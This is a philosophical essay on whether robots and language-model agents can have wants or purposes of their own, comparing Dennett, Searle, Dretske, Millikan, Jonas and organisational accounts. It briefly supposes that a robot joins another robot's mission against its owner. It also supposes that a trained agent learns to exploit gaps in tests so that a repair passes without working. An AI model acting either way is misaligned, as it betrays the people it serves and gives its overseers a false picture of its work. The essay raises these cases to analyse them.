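Suppose you want to experience life in the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to survive that long is to lie comatose in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and energy for over four hundred years. Your children and grandchildren will be dead by then, and more distant descendants may not care about you. You could put the capsule in a fixed installation with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, move away from danger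 and look for new sources of energy. Dennett points out that the fixed installation corresponds roughly to a plant and the robot to an animal.

You will be asleep, so you can't steer the robot or approve its plans. It has to recognise energy sources, anticipate dangers and decide what to do when circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, your robot will have to compete with theirs for energy, water and lubricants, and quickly estimate whether an alliance would help. You can give it the ultimate goal of preserving you, but it must work out its own subsidiary goals. Some of these may take a century to achieve, and some may be bad ideas despite your best efforts as a designer. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon your mission for a different one.

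Dennett adds that the robot would need to monitor its own internal states and could report on them. It would probably do well in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Its own opinions would be some of the best evidence available of what its states meant, whereas the coin tester had no opinions. Yet anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot only behaves as if it plans and decides.

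How plausible that is depends on the goal. Suppose the robot spends sixty years damming a river to generate power. Neither you nor anyone else wanted a dam, so the robot can't have borrowed this goal from you the way a shopping list borrows its meaning from a shopper. A critic could reply that the robot borrowed the end and worked out only the means, much as a calculator can print a total that nobody had in mind. That reply works for the dam, but it works less well for a robot that has joined another robot's mission, because it may now be acting against the interests of the only person whose purposes it was supposed to serve. The critic could trace its new purposes to the other robot's owner, but that owner may never have wanted anything of the kind.

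### What natural selection could lend

Dennett uses the story to set up a dilemma. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or intelligently, so bodies and brains do it for them, and the interests of the survival machine can then diverge from those of the genes, as when people use contraception. If the robot's purposes are merely borrowed because it was designed to help something else survive, then so are ours. If ours are original in spite of that history, then the robot could have original purposes too.

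Dennett concludes that our purposes are derived. He and Haugeland say that if you memorize your shopping list instead of writing it down, whatever stores the items in your brain has exactly the same status as the ink on a written list.

Dennett himself points out an obvious gap in the parallel. The robot's engineers think ahead, but natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and genes can't reason. If natural selection has no purposes, it is hard to see how we could have borrowed ours from it.

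Dennett answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they circulated blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. Some enzymes remove errors from the products of a cell's chemistry. Cells have these enzymes because what they remove are errors, though the enzymes do not represent them as errors. Dennett says that nature "appreciated" reasons like these without representing them, and that biologists commit themselves to this much when they say that eyes are for seeing. If any intentionality is original, in the sense that it is not borrowed from a further source, he attributes it to natural selection, which has no mind.

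This is the weakest part of his argument. Hearts spread because they circulated blood, but that is a fact about causes. Dennett accepts that we could describe the whole process without talk of appreciation, though the description would be cumbersome and would miss general patterns. The causal history may explain what hearts are for, but it doesn't give anyone an aim. In one of his own examples, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which serves to remove its competitors, although the chick surely has no inkling of this. Natural selection explains what the rolling is for, but it doesn't show that the chick is trying to get rid of rivals. So someone who believes in original purposes can accept Darwin and say that aims first came into the world with creatures like us. If a purpose is derived only when it comes from a maker or a user, ours are original, because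 natural selection is literally neither.

This protects our purposes, but it doesn't do much to show that the robot has none. The believer now has to say that having a maker with intentions disqualifies the robot. Imagine two identical survival machines, one designed by engineers and the other produced by blind variation and selection that nobody set up. They would plan and bargain in the same ways, yet on this view only the undesigned one would have purposes of its own, which seems arbitrary. People also acquire purposes from others who meant them to. A mother who wants her daughter to be a doctor may raise her to want that too, but the grown daughter's ambition is still her own.

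A purpose can be "derived" in the sense that it depends on people to interpret it, or only in the sense that it came from someone else. A shopping list would guide nobody if everyone forgot the language it was written in. The daughter's ambition came from her mother but no longer depends on her. The sleeper's robot is more like the daughter, because its goals continue to guide its behavior whether or not anyone interprets them. Dennett's story is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that a designed thing could never have purposes of its own. It doesn't establish that the robot has any, since something else, such as the lack of a living body, might still prevent it from having them.

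### The price of Dennett's answer

Dennett thinks that our thoughts, like the states of the coin tester, get their content from what they are for, and that natural selection left no manual in which we could look this up. He openly accepts the awkward consequence that when two interpretations of a function fit the evidence equally well, there is no fact about which is correct.

If a frog swallows a lead pellet that someone has tossed at it, we could say that its eye wrongly signaled a fly or that it correctly signaled a dark moving patch. A sufficiently cautious interpreter can always choose a reading on which the frog never makes a mistake, but a bolder reading may tell us more. Many animals, from fish to humans, have neural machinery that is very sensitive to symmetry around a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, the main things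 that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. On his reading, the signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", so a fish that gets ready to flee from a harmless symmetrical pattern has made a mistake, even though its detector was right on the cautious reading.

The same thing can happen with people. Dennett adapts a type of example made famous by Hilary Putnam. A tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, a related gas, they call it glug as well. Whether they are wrong depends on whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that family, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles that. Dennett thinks the question has no answer. If so, when one of them wants glug for a lamp, there is no fact about whether he wants methane in particular, and he couldn't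 find one by looking into his own mind.

Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, voices some sympathy for the conviction that it is bizarre to suppose we have only indirect access to what we mean by "plus". Dennett replies that anyone who keeps this conviction must give up the idea that we are simply products of natural selection. That doesn't follow, because a naturalist could hold that brains fix meanings in a way that doesn't depend on their evolutionary history.

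Imprecision about what someone wants is less of a problem than it sounds. The man with the lamp may not want methane as opposed to acetylene, but he certainly doesn't want milk, and most everyday explanations of behaviour need nothing more precise. Imprecision is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped for a sharp line between things that have purposes of their own and things that don't. If the best answer to "what is it for?" is only the most useful interpretation, there may be no exact answer for some robots.

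### Fodor and Dretske

The coin tester became a test case because, when Dennett proposed it in a discussion, Fodor replied that such cases were irrelevant. Fodor agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality. He wanted to explain error without appealing to evolution. Suppose I mistake a cow for a horse and say "horse". The cow makes me say it only because the word is already connected with horses, but horses would make me say it even if cows never did. Fodor thought this asymmetry could explain why the word means horse.

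Dennett asks how Fodor can tell that the word "horse" doesn't mean "horse or horse-like quadruped". He thinks Fodor must either rely on introspection or go back to asking what the mechanism is supposed to do. Even if Fodor has an answer, his theory gives little support to his dismissal of artefacts, because the theory is about patterns of causes and nothing in it obviously prevents a robot's internal symbols from having the same pattern.

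Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the Mental*, said that although he lacked many specialised skills, even the most sophisticated computers, unlike him, lacked something essential to membership in "the society of rational agents". His reason was that the meaning we give to a computer's symbols is irrelevant to what the computer does with them. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, added that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. A pocket calculator adds 40 and 25 in the same way whether the numbers are rents or temperatures.

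This is a better reason than the fact that somebody made the machine, but the survival machine doesn't obviously fail the test. If one of its signals indicates a flood, the robot's survival depends on whether it treats the signal as indicating one. Dretske partly accepted this. He told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality, though only by learning and not at its creation. So he and Dennett disagree less about the robot than Dretske's 1985 address suggests.

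Dretske also had a good objection to making meaning depend on interpretation. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his comparison with cooking. Just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't list anyone's interpretive attitudes, because an interpreter already has thoughts. He preferred to build minds from simpler parts that have original intentionality, and he thought such parts were common. According to the notes, a compass from a hardware store would qualify. But a compass doesn't want to point north, so if he is right about compasses, wanting must require more than original intentionality.

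### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Searle argued against a different claim, that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story.

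Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the batches as background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes back as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he could run any program this way and understand nothing.

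Some of Searle's critics at Yale replied that the computer needed a body. They said it would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs that could move about and hammer nails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea behind this robot reply is that symbols get their meaning from the agent's causal relations with the things they stand for.

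Searle first points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself in the room, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out work the motors, but he doesn't know this. He can't see what is in front of the robot, and he doesn't intend to move its arm. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program. He grants that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person. But he thinks we would change our minds if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he didn't understand.

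We can adapt the example to wanting. The robot's battery runs low, a symbol arrives, Searle looks up the rule and passes out another symbol, and the robot walks to its charger. Searle doesn't want the robot to get there, since he doesn't know there is a charger. But it doesn't follow that the robot doesn't want to, because Searle is only a component, like one of the thirsty woman's neurons. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett defended his similar claim that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle had compared this to insisting that a person digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that the comparison changes if the verb is "enjoy", because a person enjoys the pizza but no part of him does.

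A related objection is that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply is strong when the system only exchanges written messages, although Ned Block, according to the Texas course notes, thinks the man could unknowingly be running a system that understands Chinese. The reply is weaker for a robot. Searle can't memorise a camera or a pair of legs, and turning light into symbols isn't a matter of following rules about symbols, so part of the robot will always be outside him. He hasn't shown that the robot wants nothing, but he has given a good reason not to treat its trip to the charger as proof that it wants something.

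Searle says that a machine could obviously think, because we are such machines. He says the same about a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, so he doesn't claim that people differ in kind from all artefacts. He treats whether a different chemistry would work as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He distinguishes things with the causal powers of a brain from things that only run a program. But he doesn't identify those powers, so nobody can yet use the distinction to tell which robots have them.

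The sleeper's robot is also a problem for Searle's view that any intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. By the year 2300, the robot's programmers are dead and its only user is comatose. Searle would have to say either that the robot's projects have no purpose at that time or that they serve the purposes of someone who can't think about them. The second option isn't absurd, since executors carry out the wishes of the dead, but executors understand the will and have purposes of their own.

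### Whether a designed machine can act of its own accord

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, treats the same puzzle as a question about action. If a robot's design completely determines its purpose, why think it could ever act of its own accord, rather than merely extend its designer's agency? Sceptics usually name a property that every original agent must have and no machine could have. The strength of their case depends on the property they choose.

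He examines an argument that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. She held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking, with endorsement, "I shall do A". This requires a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker argued that a machine can only process third-person information by rules, that no amount of such processing would produce a first-person perspective, and that computers therefore can't act.

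Berkich replies that Baker's requirement is too demanding even for people. A caveman who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger acts intentionally, but he might die if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Davidson's theory of action requires the agent to have a belief about what its own action will bring about, but not to think of itself as "I". Baker later moved toward this view, allowing that a dog that wants its bone and digs where the bone is buried reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

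He also thinks her picture of programming was too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car in which the notches on a disk set the route. But robots can collect information no programmer supplied and learn by trial and error. Some programs evolve by mutation and culling, and others write programs of their own. Berkich's main example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they built maps and chose their routes by comparing obstacles and slopes. He calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort and admits that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

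This is a convincing reply to Baker, at least for simple actions, but it leaves much of the puzzle about acting of one's own accord unsolved. The rovers worked out how to reach a place that people had chosen. Berkich says that evolved programs, strictly speaking, have no programmer, but people usually still set the standard that decides which programs survive. A taxi driver gets her destination from someone else, yet she has her own reasons for driving there, such as wanting the fare. Berkich describes nothing comparable in the rovers. Davidson's theory explains what it is to act on a want, but not what makes the want the agent's own.

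## Naturalistic accounts of wants and purposes, tried on the same cases

Naturalists have given several answers to the question of what makes a purpose a thing's own. Some look at how the thing behaves now, some at how it came to behave that way, and some at how its parts depend on one another. The answers are easiest to compare if we try each of them on the same six cases:

- a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees;
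- a bacterium swimming towards sugar;
- the cleaning robot on its way to the charger;
- a language-model agent that somebody has asked to repair a faulty program;
- the thirsty woman on her way to the kitchen;
- a duplicate of the woman that came together by chance a moment ago and is also on its way to the kitchen.

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* can't steer. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. But it tumbles less often while its chemistry detects that the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so it drifts towards the source.

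The duplicate comes from Davidson's 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, which walks off and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that the copy would really recognise anyone or mean anything by its words, because it had never met anyone or learned a word. In our version the original woman survives, which makes no difference to the argument. Her duplicate has no maker from whom it could have borrowed its purposes. It shares her present organisation but none of her history, so whether an account grants it wants and purposes shows whether that account relies on organisation or history.

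### Feedback

The oldest of the modern accounts, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), proposes classifying behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside, ignoring what the behaving object consists of. Behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" when negative feedback controls it, that is, when the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees, and the heating runs until the error reaches zero.

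This definition doesn't make every machine teleological. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any particular final state, and a gun doesn't qualify because people can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on its target does qualify, and the paper called its purposefulness intrinsic. The paper also ranked teleological behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggested that people may differ from other mammals in managing higher orders of prediction, which would be a difference of degree.

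Their best evidence that animals and machines work alike came from patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A badly damped machine misses a moving target in the same way, because each correction overshoots. This is good evidence that feedback guides our movements. But the patient presumably wants the water as much as anybody else. Only the steering has gone wrong, so the example suggests that feedback helps people get what they want, not that wanting consists in feedback.

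All six cases pass this test. The language-model agent passes when it runs the program, reads the error messages and keeps editing until the errors stop. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw deep structural differences between organisms and machines, but none in their broad classes of behaviour. They thought engineers might one day build robots out of proteins, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or made in a laboratory.

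They admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and the philosopher Richard Taylor raised further objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that by their definition of behaviour, a motionless object is behaving if the things around it move. He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper, and rebuked him for not saying what he thought purpose was. Taylor accepted the rebuke but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He proposed that purposeful behaviour arises from a desire for some outcome together with a belief about how to get it, neither of which has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair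 collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

Taylor's proposal is close to the standard theory of agency, and it can't explain what a desire is, because it uses desire to define purpose. His worry about picking out the goal is his stronger point. A defender of the feedback account can say that we find the goal by changing the conditions and seeing what the behaviour keeps constant. But suppose someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat. The heating now stays off while the room gets cold, because the device keeps its own sensor at a constant temperature. Judged by its behaviour alone, the device is working well, and we call this a fault only because we know that the people who installed it wanted a warm room. The same problem arose about meaning with the coin tester in Panama.

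### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote a critique of cybernetics in the early 1950s, thought its founders had confused serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose without having one of its own. Jonas tried to show that the same is true of the homing torpedo, even though nobody is holding it.

Sachs reconstructs Jonas's argument in *Naturalized Teleology*. If a human pilot steers the torpedo towards a ship, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is only the instrument. If a regulator that connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder replaces the pilot, the regulator is one more mechanical part. It is no better able than the others to keep itself from running down, so it has no purpose of its own. Jonas thought it also made no sense to suppose that a purpose had suddenly passed to the torpedo as a whole, which still serves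 whoever launched it.

This argument about replacement isn't conclusive. It shows that the regulator need not inherit the pilot's purpose, but the regulator could have a purpose without inheriting it. The torpedo as a whole is what matters, and there Jonas mostly reports his impression.

Jonas's positive account is more convincing. He held that an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to go on existing. It doesn't depend on any particular matter, since all of it gets replaced, but it always needs more. He called this "needful freedom". A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an animal that stops this exchange for long dies. So water matters to the woman in a way that the ship doesn't matter to the torpedo. The feedback account describes how sensing guides movement but leaves out the need or concern that makes an animal move. On this view, feedback may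 be necessary for having a purpose, but it isn't sufficient.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, defends a similar criticism, that a goal must originate in an agent whose goal it is. According to Nahas, the cyberneticists tried to explain organisms on the model of artefacts, but we can only make sense of artefacts' purposes once we understand agents. That is surely right about kettles and torpedoes, but it doesn't settle whether an artefact could itself become an agent. To answer that, we need to know what agents have that torpedoes lack.

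Jonas doubted that science could explain need. He imagined an onlooker who knew the laws of physics and the position of every particle but nothing else. This onlooker would see molecules streaming through a region of space and would have no reason to regard the pattern they formed as a single living thing. Jonas thought we recognise organisms because we are alive ourselves and know need from our own experience. But even if we first learned about need by being alive, science could still explain it, just as it explained heat, which people first learned about by feeling it.

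### Selection history

The philosopher Larry Wright used a thing's history to distinguish its function from what it merely does. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there, so on his 1973 account pumping blood is their function. He treated goals similarly. An animal does something for the sake of food if doing it tends to produce food and the animal does it because of that tendency.

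Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's definition. A scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so on Wright's definition releasing gas is the leak's function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this result. On her account, a trait has a "proper function" if it descends from earlier traits and what those traits did helps explain why they were copied. The leak has no proper function because it was not produced by copying.

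For Millikan, a desire is a state whose function is to help bring about what it represents. It can have this function even if desires rarely succeed, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though hardly any do. Millikan uses the chameleon to explain how evolution could give a function even to a desire that none of our distant ancestors had, such as a wish to visit Lisbon. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, to match a surface that no chameleon has ever sat on. The pattern still has the function of matching that surface, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to produce matching patterns. A mechanism that evolved to form useful desires could give a new desire a function in the same way.

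In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* will gather around some sugars that it can't use as food. Judged by its feedback alone, such a bacterium succeeds. On Millikan's account it has made a mistake, because its history matters too, and its ancestors' receptors spread because they led to food. The thermostat and the robot also have functions on this account, but these count as borrowed because they come from the designers' intentions.

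The language-model agent is harder to classify. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, keeping changes that improve its score. Some of the model's dispositions therefore exist because of what they achieved, which is enough to satisfy something like Wright's formula. But training adjusts a single set of numbers rather than producing a line of ancestors and copies, and the developers chose the score. A follower of Millikan could reasonably accept or deny that these dispositions have purposes.

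McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, uses functions for a different purpose, to explain when a movement caused by a part counts as something done by the whole. If a quarterback throws the ball and a receiver carries it over the line, the team has scored, because the rules give each player a role in pursuing the team's ends. Similarly, McAdam argues, a person moved by a desire can still be the one who acts, because the function of desire is to direct the whole creature towards its good. He applies this account to robots as well as to teams and animals, and it gives us a reason to say that the robot goes to its charger, rather than that its battery sensor sends it there. But the robot got its characteristic ends from its makers, so a thing can move itself in McAdam's sense without having ends of its own.

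The duplicate makes the historical accounts hard to accept. Millikan says that a being formed by accident would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because it has the wrong history. On her view, the duplicate doesn't want water when it reaches for the tap. Most people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what wants are, as chemists did for water when they identified it with H2O, rather than analysing how we ordinarily use the word "want". A being that has never existed, she argues, no more counts against her theory than an imaginary liquid that looks like water does against chemistry.

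The reply is partly fair, since a good theory may overrule an intuition. But a want is supposed to help explain action, and the same state of the nervous system sends both women to the kitchen. If it explains why one of them goes, it is hard to see why it doesn't explain why the other does. Selection explains well why people have states like thirst, but less well why this person is walking to the kitchen now.

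### Learning within one lifetime

Dretske also relied on history, but on the history of the individual. This theory lies behind his concession to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though only by learning. The mature version, which he published in 1988, is roughly as follows. Suppose that a certain state of a dog's brain occurs when someone opens a tin. Once or twice the dog happens to run to the kitchen when it is in this state, and gets fed. The food strengthens the connection between the state and the running because the state indicates that food is coming, so what the state indicates now helps to explain what the dog does. A desire is a state that makes some outcome rewarding, as hunger makes food strengthen whatever led to it.

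The thermostat fails on Dretske's account because engineers connected its sensor to the heating. The sensor's state indicates the temperature, but this explains why the connection exists only by way of what the engineers wanted. The bacterium fails too, because it inherited its connections. The account therefore excludes instinct, and implies that a newborn baby's first search for milk is not an action for a reason. An ordinary cleaning robot fails for the same reason as the thermostat. A robot that learned by trial and error how to reach its charger would have a better claim, at least to having states that mean something to it.

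Fodor was objecting to an earlier version, from 1981. In that version, a teacher corrects a child until she says "horse" only when there is a horse, and if she later says it of a cow, she is mistaken. Fodor objected that there is no clear line between learning the word and using it in earnest. He added that even a sharp line wouldn't help. If a cow had passed at dusk during the lessons, the child would have said "horse" then too, so she had learned to respond to anything that was either a horse or a cow at dusk.

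The first complaint isn't very serious, since a period can end without a sharp boundary, as childhood does. It doesn't hold for many language-model agents, because their developers stop the training and fix the model's internal numbers before release. Fodor's second complaint applies fully to these agents. Suppose that in training, the agent earns reward for a repaired program that passes a set of tests. A repair that merely exploits a gap in the tests would have earned the same reward, so the training alone can't settle whether the agent has learned to aim at working programs or at passing tests. Dretske could answer that the fact that actually led to the reward counts, not what would have led to it. That helps if every rewarded repair really worked and some of them might not have passed, but in practice working and passing usually went together.

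Training a language model may also not count as learning in Dretske's sense. A dog trainer decides what to reward, as a model's developers do, but the biscuit works only because the dog already likes biscuits. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly, so the model doesn't have to find the score rewarding first. Finding out whether something like a desire develops during training requires testing the models.

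The duplicate starts without wants and acquires them as it learns. Fodor's first complaint becomes awkward again here, because the duplicate drinks a glass of water one day and another the next, and no particular glass seems to be the first one it wanted.

### Self-maintenance

The organisational account lets us accept what Jonas said about need without accepting his doubts about science. Its main statement is a 2015 book by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, and its central term is "closure of constraints". A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Constraints form a closed system when each depends on others in the system for its existence. A cell's membrane holds its enzymes close enough together to work, and some of those enzymes help make the materials that renew the membrane. The cell remains open to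 matter and energy, and would fall apart without them.

Sachs argues that this explains needful freedom after all, through a different kind of circular causation from the one the cyberneticists had in mind. In a feedback loop, existing parts keep some quantity steady, whereas the loop in a cell also produces the parts. On this view, sugar is good for the bacterium regardless of anyone's opinion, because it would soon die without nourishment.

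Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes agency on this account as the capacity of such a system to interact with its surroundings in ways that maintain its own organisation. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for "minimal agency". The system must distinguish itself from its environment by its own activity, sometimes initiate its interactions rather than just undergo them, and regulate those interactions by a norm based on its own continued existence.

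The bacterium and the woman meet all three. The robot does not, since its wheels, motor and casing would still be there if it never docked again. The language-model agent is even further from meeting them, since the file that contains the model stays the same whether or not the agent repairs the program. Its usefulness may keep its owners paying for the computers, but this doesn't distinguish it from a hammer, which is also kept because it is useful. The duplicate's cells start renewing one another at once, so it has ends of its own almost from the first moment. Its lack of a past doesn't matter, except perhaps for the first second or so, before its parts have had time to do anything for each other.

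The main difficulty is that people want many things that have nothing to do with staying alive. Someone may want to finish a poem, and a hunger striker wants something that may kill her. Nahas makes the related criticism that this approach explains a lot about how purposes are physically realised, but can then use purposes to explain only a narrower range of things. Some defenders reply that habits and ways of life can sustain themselves too. A habit of writing in the mornings lasts through practice, and a person can act to protect it as an organism acts to protect its body.

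If this reply works, it accounts for the poem but weakens the case against robots. A robot without a metabolism might have habits that sustain themselves through use. If such habits are enough for wanting to write, it isn't clear why they aren't enough for wanting to sweep. A defender could insist that only a living body can give habits a purpose. That would exclude the robot, but the poet's wants would then have to get their purpose from her metabolism, and it is hard to see how they do.

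### A smaller thing inside a larger field

In *Machine wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea starts from the claim that wants are physical things or events rather than ideas. No chain of logic can end in a want, so a machine that only did logic would never want anything. To build one that does, we first need to know what physical structure goal-directed systems share. He proposes that in each of them, a smaller entity moves inside a larger field that contains and directs it. The smaller entity also moves partly on its own, so it can stray and then return.

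The bacterium in a cloud of sugar fits this account well. It wanders at random within a gradient many times its own size, and the gradient brings it back. A robot that follows a beam to its charger also fits, as long as the beam is wide enough to wander in. In both cases the field is outside the thing that moves. McShea suggests that in human wanting, the mechanism that produces behaviour probably sits inside a field within the brain. The woman's thirst would then surround and bias whatever selects her next movement, which is roughly how being very thirsty feels. Her duplicate has the same brain, so the account applies equally to it. The thermostat barely qualifies even as goal-directed, because its sensor can hardly depart from the temperature of the air around it.

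McShea thinks the containment could in principle be virtual, so ordinary computers could simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he also gives weight to the idea that goal direction works better when the containment is physical, and that we may need a new kind of hardware. Until someone settles whether virtual containment is enough, it is unclear whether the language-model agent has wants on this account.

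The opening argument is weaker than the proposal it leads to. The conclusion of an argument is a proposition and not a want, but a computer carrying out logical steps is a physical machine with physical states, as a brain is. The fact that its states can stand for propositions doesn't show that they can't also be wants. The proposal may also be too generous. A marble in a bowl strays and returns under the influence of a larger field, and nobody thinks it has a goal. McShea can reply that the marble moves only when something pushes it, while the bacterium swims under its own power. That sounds right, but it means that having a goal depends partly on the source of the movement and not only on the nesting.

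### Interpretation

Dennett's account depends least on what is inside a thing. On his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then expecting it to act accordingly. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended.

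The thermostat barely passes. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but this helps us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from its instruction leaflet. Dennett imagined enriching such a device step by step, first with several ways of checking the temperature, then with a choice of fuels and a way to order more when supplies ran low. Talk of its beliefs and wants would become more and more useful, but he thought it would not suddenly become true at any point. The bacterium and the robot rank a little above the thermostat, the robot especially if it can find another route when a chair is in the way. The language-model agent ranks higher, because someone who knows what it was asked to do can often guess its next several steps. Researchers have begun to test how well such guesses hold up in unfamiliar conditions. The woman and her duplicate rank equal at the top, since we would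 predict the same of both.

Dretske's objection that a recipe for thought can't include interpreters, since they already think, applies here. Dennett answers that the patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from the physics alone, but don't know that the broker is placing an order. They would miss that he could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, with quite different movements. The Martians resemble Jonas's onlooker, who also knew all the physics and missed something. Jonas concluded that science leaves out life, while Dennett concluded only that one can know every detail and still overlook a pattern in the details.

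Ned Block raised a different problem, which we can adapt to a robot that works from a gigantic list pairing every possible history of signals from its sensors with a suitable movement. We could predict this robot perfectly well by treating it as having wants, but it has nothing inside it except the list. Dennett replies that no one could build it, because the list would soon be too big for the universe to hold, and that anything that really behaves so flexibly must have more going on inside. He is right about the list's size, but his reply concedes something to Block, because it treats flexible behaviour as a sign of the right inner organisation, and we would still need to know what that organisation is.

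### The verdicts side by side

The table records whether each thing has purposes on each account. "Borrowed" means that it has purposes that come from its makers.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Cleaning robot | Language-model agent | Person | Chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | yes | yes | yes | yes, if results guide it | yes | yes |
| Selection history | borrowed | yes | borrowed | unclear | yes | no |
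| Individual learning | no | no | only if it learns | unclear | yes | not at first |
| Self-maintenance | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nested structure | hardly | a goal but no want | a goal at most | unclear | probably | probably |
| Interpretation | barely | slightly | slightly | to some extent | yes | yes |

Only the person passes in every row, as expected, since these accounts were written with people in mind as the clearest case. The bacterium and the language-model agent nearly swap results between rows, so machines are not moving towards us along a single scale.

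On the feedback and interpretation accounts, people differ from present robots only in degree. We predict further ahead, pursue more ends and find more ways of reaching them. On Dretske's account, the important distinction is between things that learn and things that don't. Some robots already learn, or come close to it, and otherwise differ from us only in degree.

On accounts based on self-maintenance, the difference between humans and robots is one of kind, in the sense that a robot vacuum cleaner could become far more intelligent without coming any closer to renewing its own parts. The same is true of accounts based on selection history, since becoming more skilled would not give a robot ancestors. On McShea's account, the answer depends on whether the containment has to be physical, in which case better software would not help.

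These accounts do not exclude robots for good. To satisfy the organisational account, a robot would have to make and replace its own parts from materials it collected, and it would have to fall apart if it stopped. To satisfy Millikan's account, robots would have to copy themselves over many generations, with the successful ones leaving more copies. Engineers could not choose which ones succeeded, or the purposes might still be the engineers' own. Dennett's survival machine, which guards a sleeper, would satisfy neither account as he described it, even though it bargains and plans.

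### What a successful account has to do

The accounts can't all be right, and one way to choose between them is to ask what an account of purpose is for. Fulda sets two requirements. The first, causal location, is that the account must specify which physical conditions make something an agent, without using words like "agent" or "goal". Otherwise it has not shown how agents fit into the natural world. The second, explanatory indispensability, is that the goal must explain something that a description of the causes leaves out. Otherwise we could leave the goal out of the explanation without losing anything.

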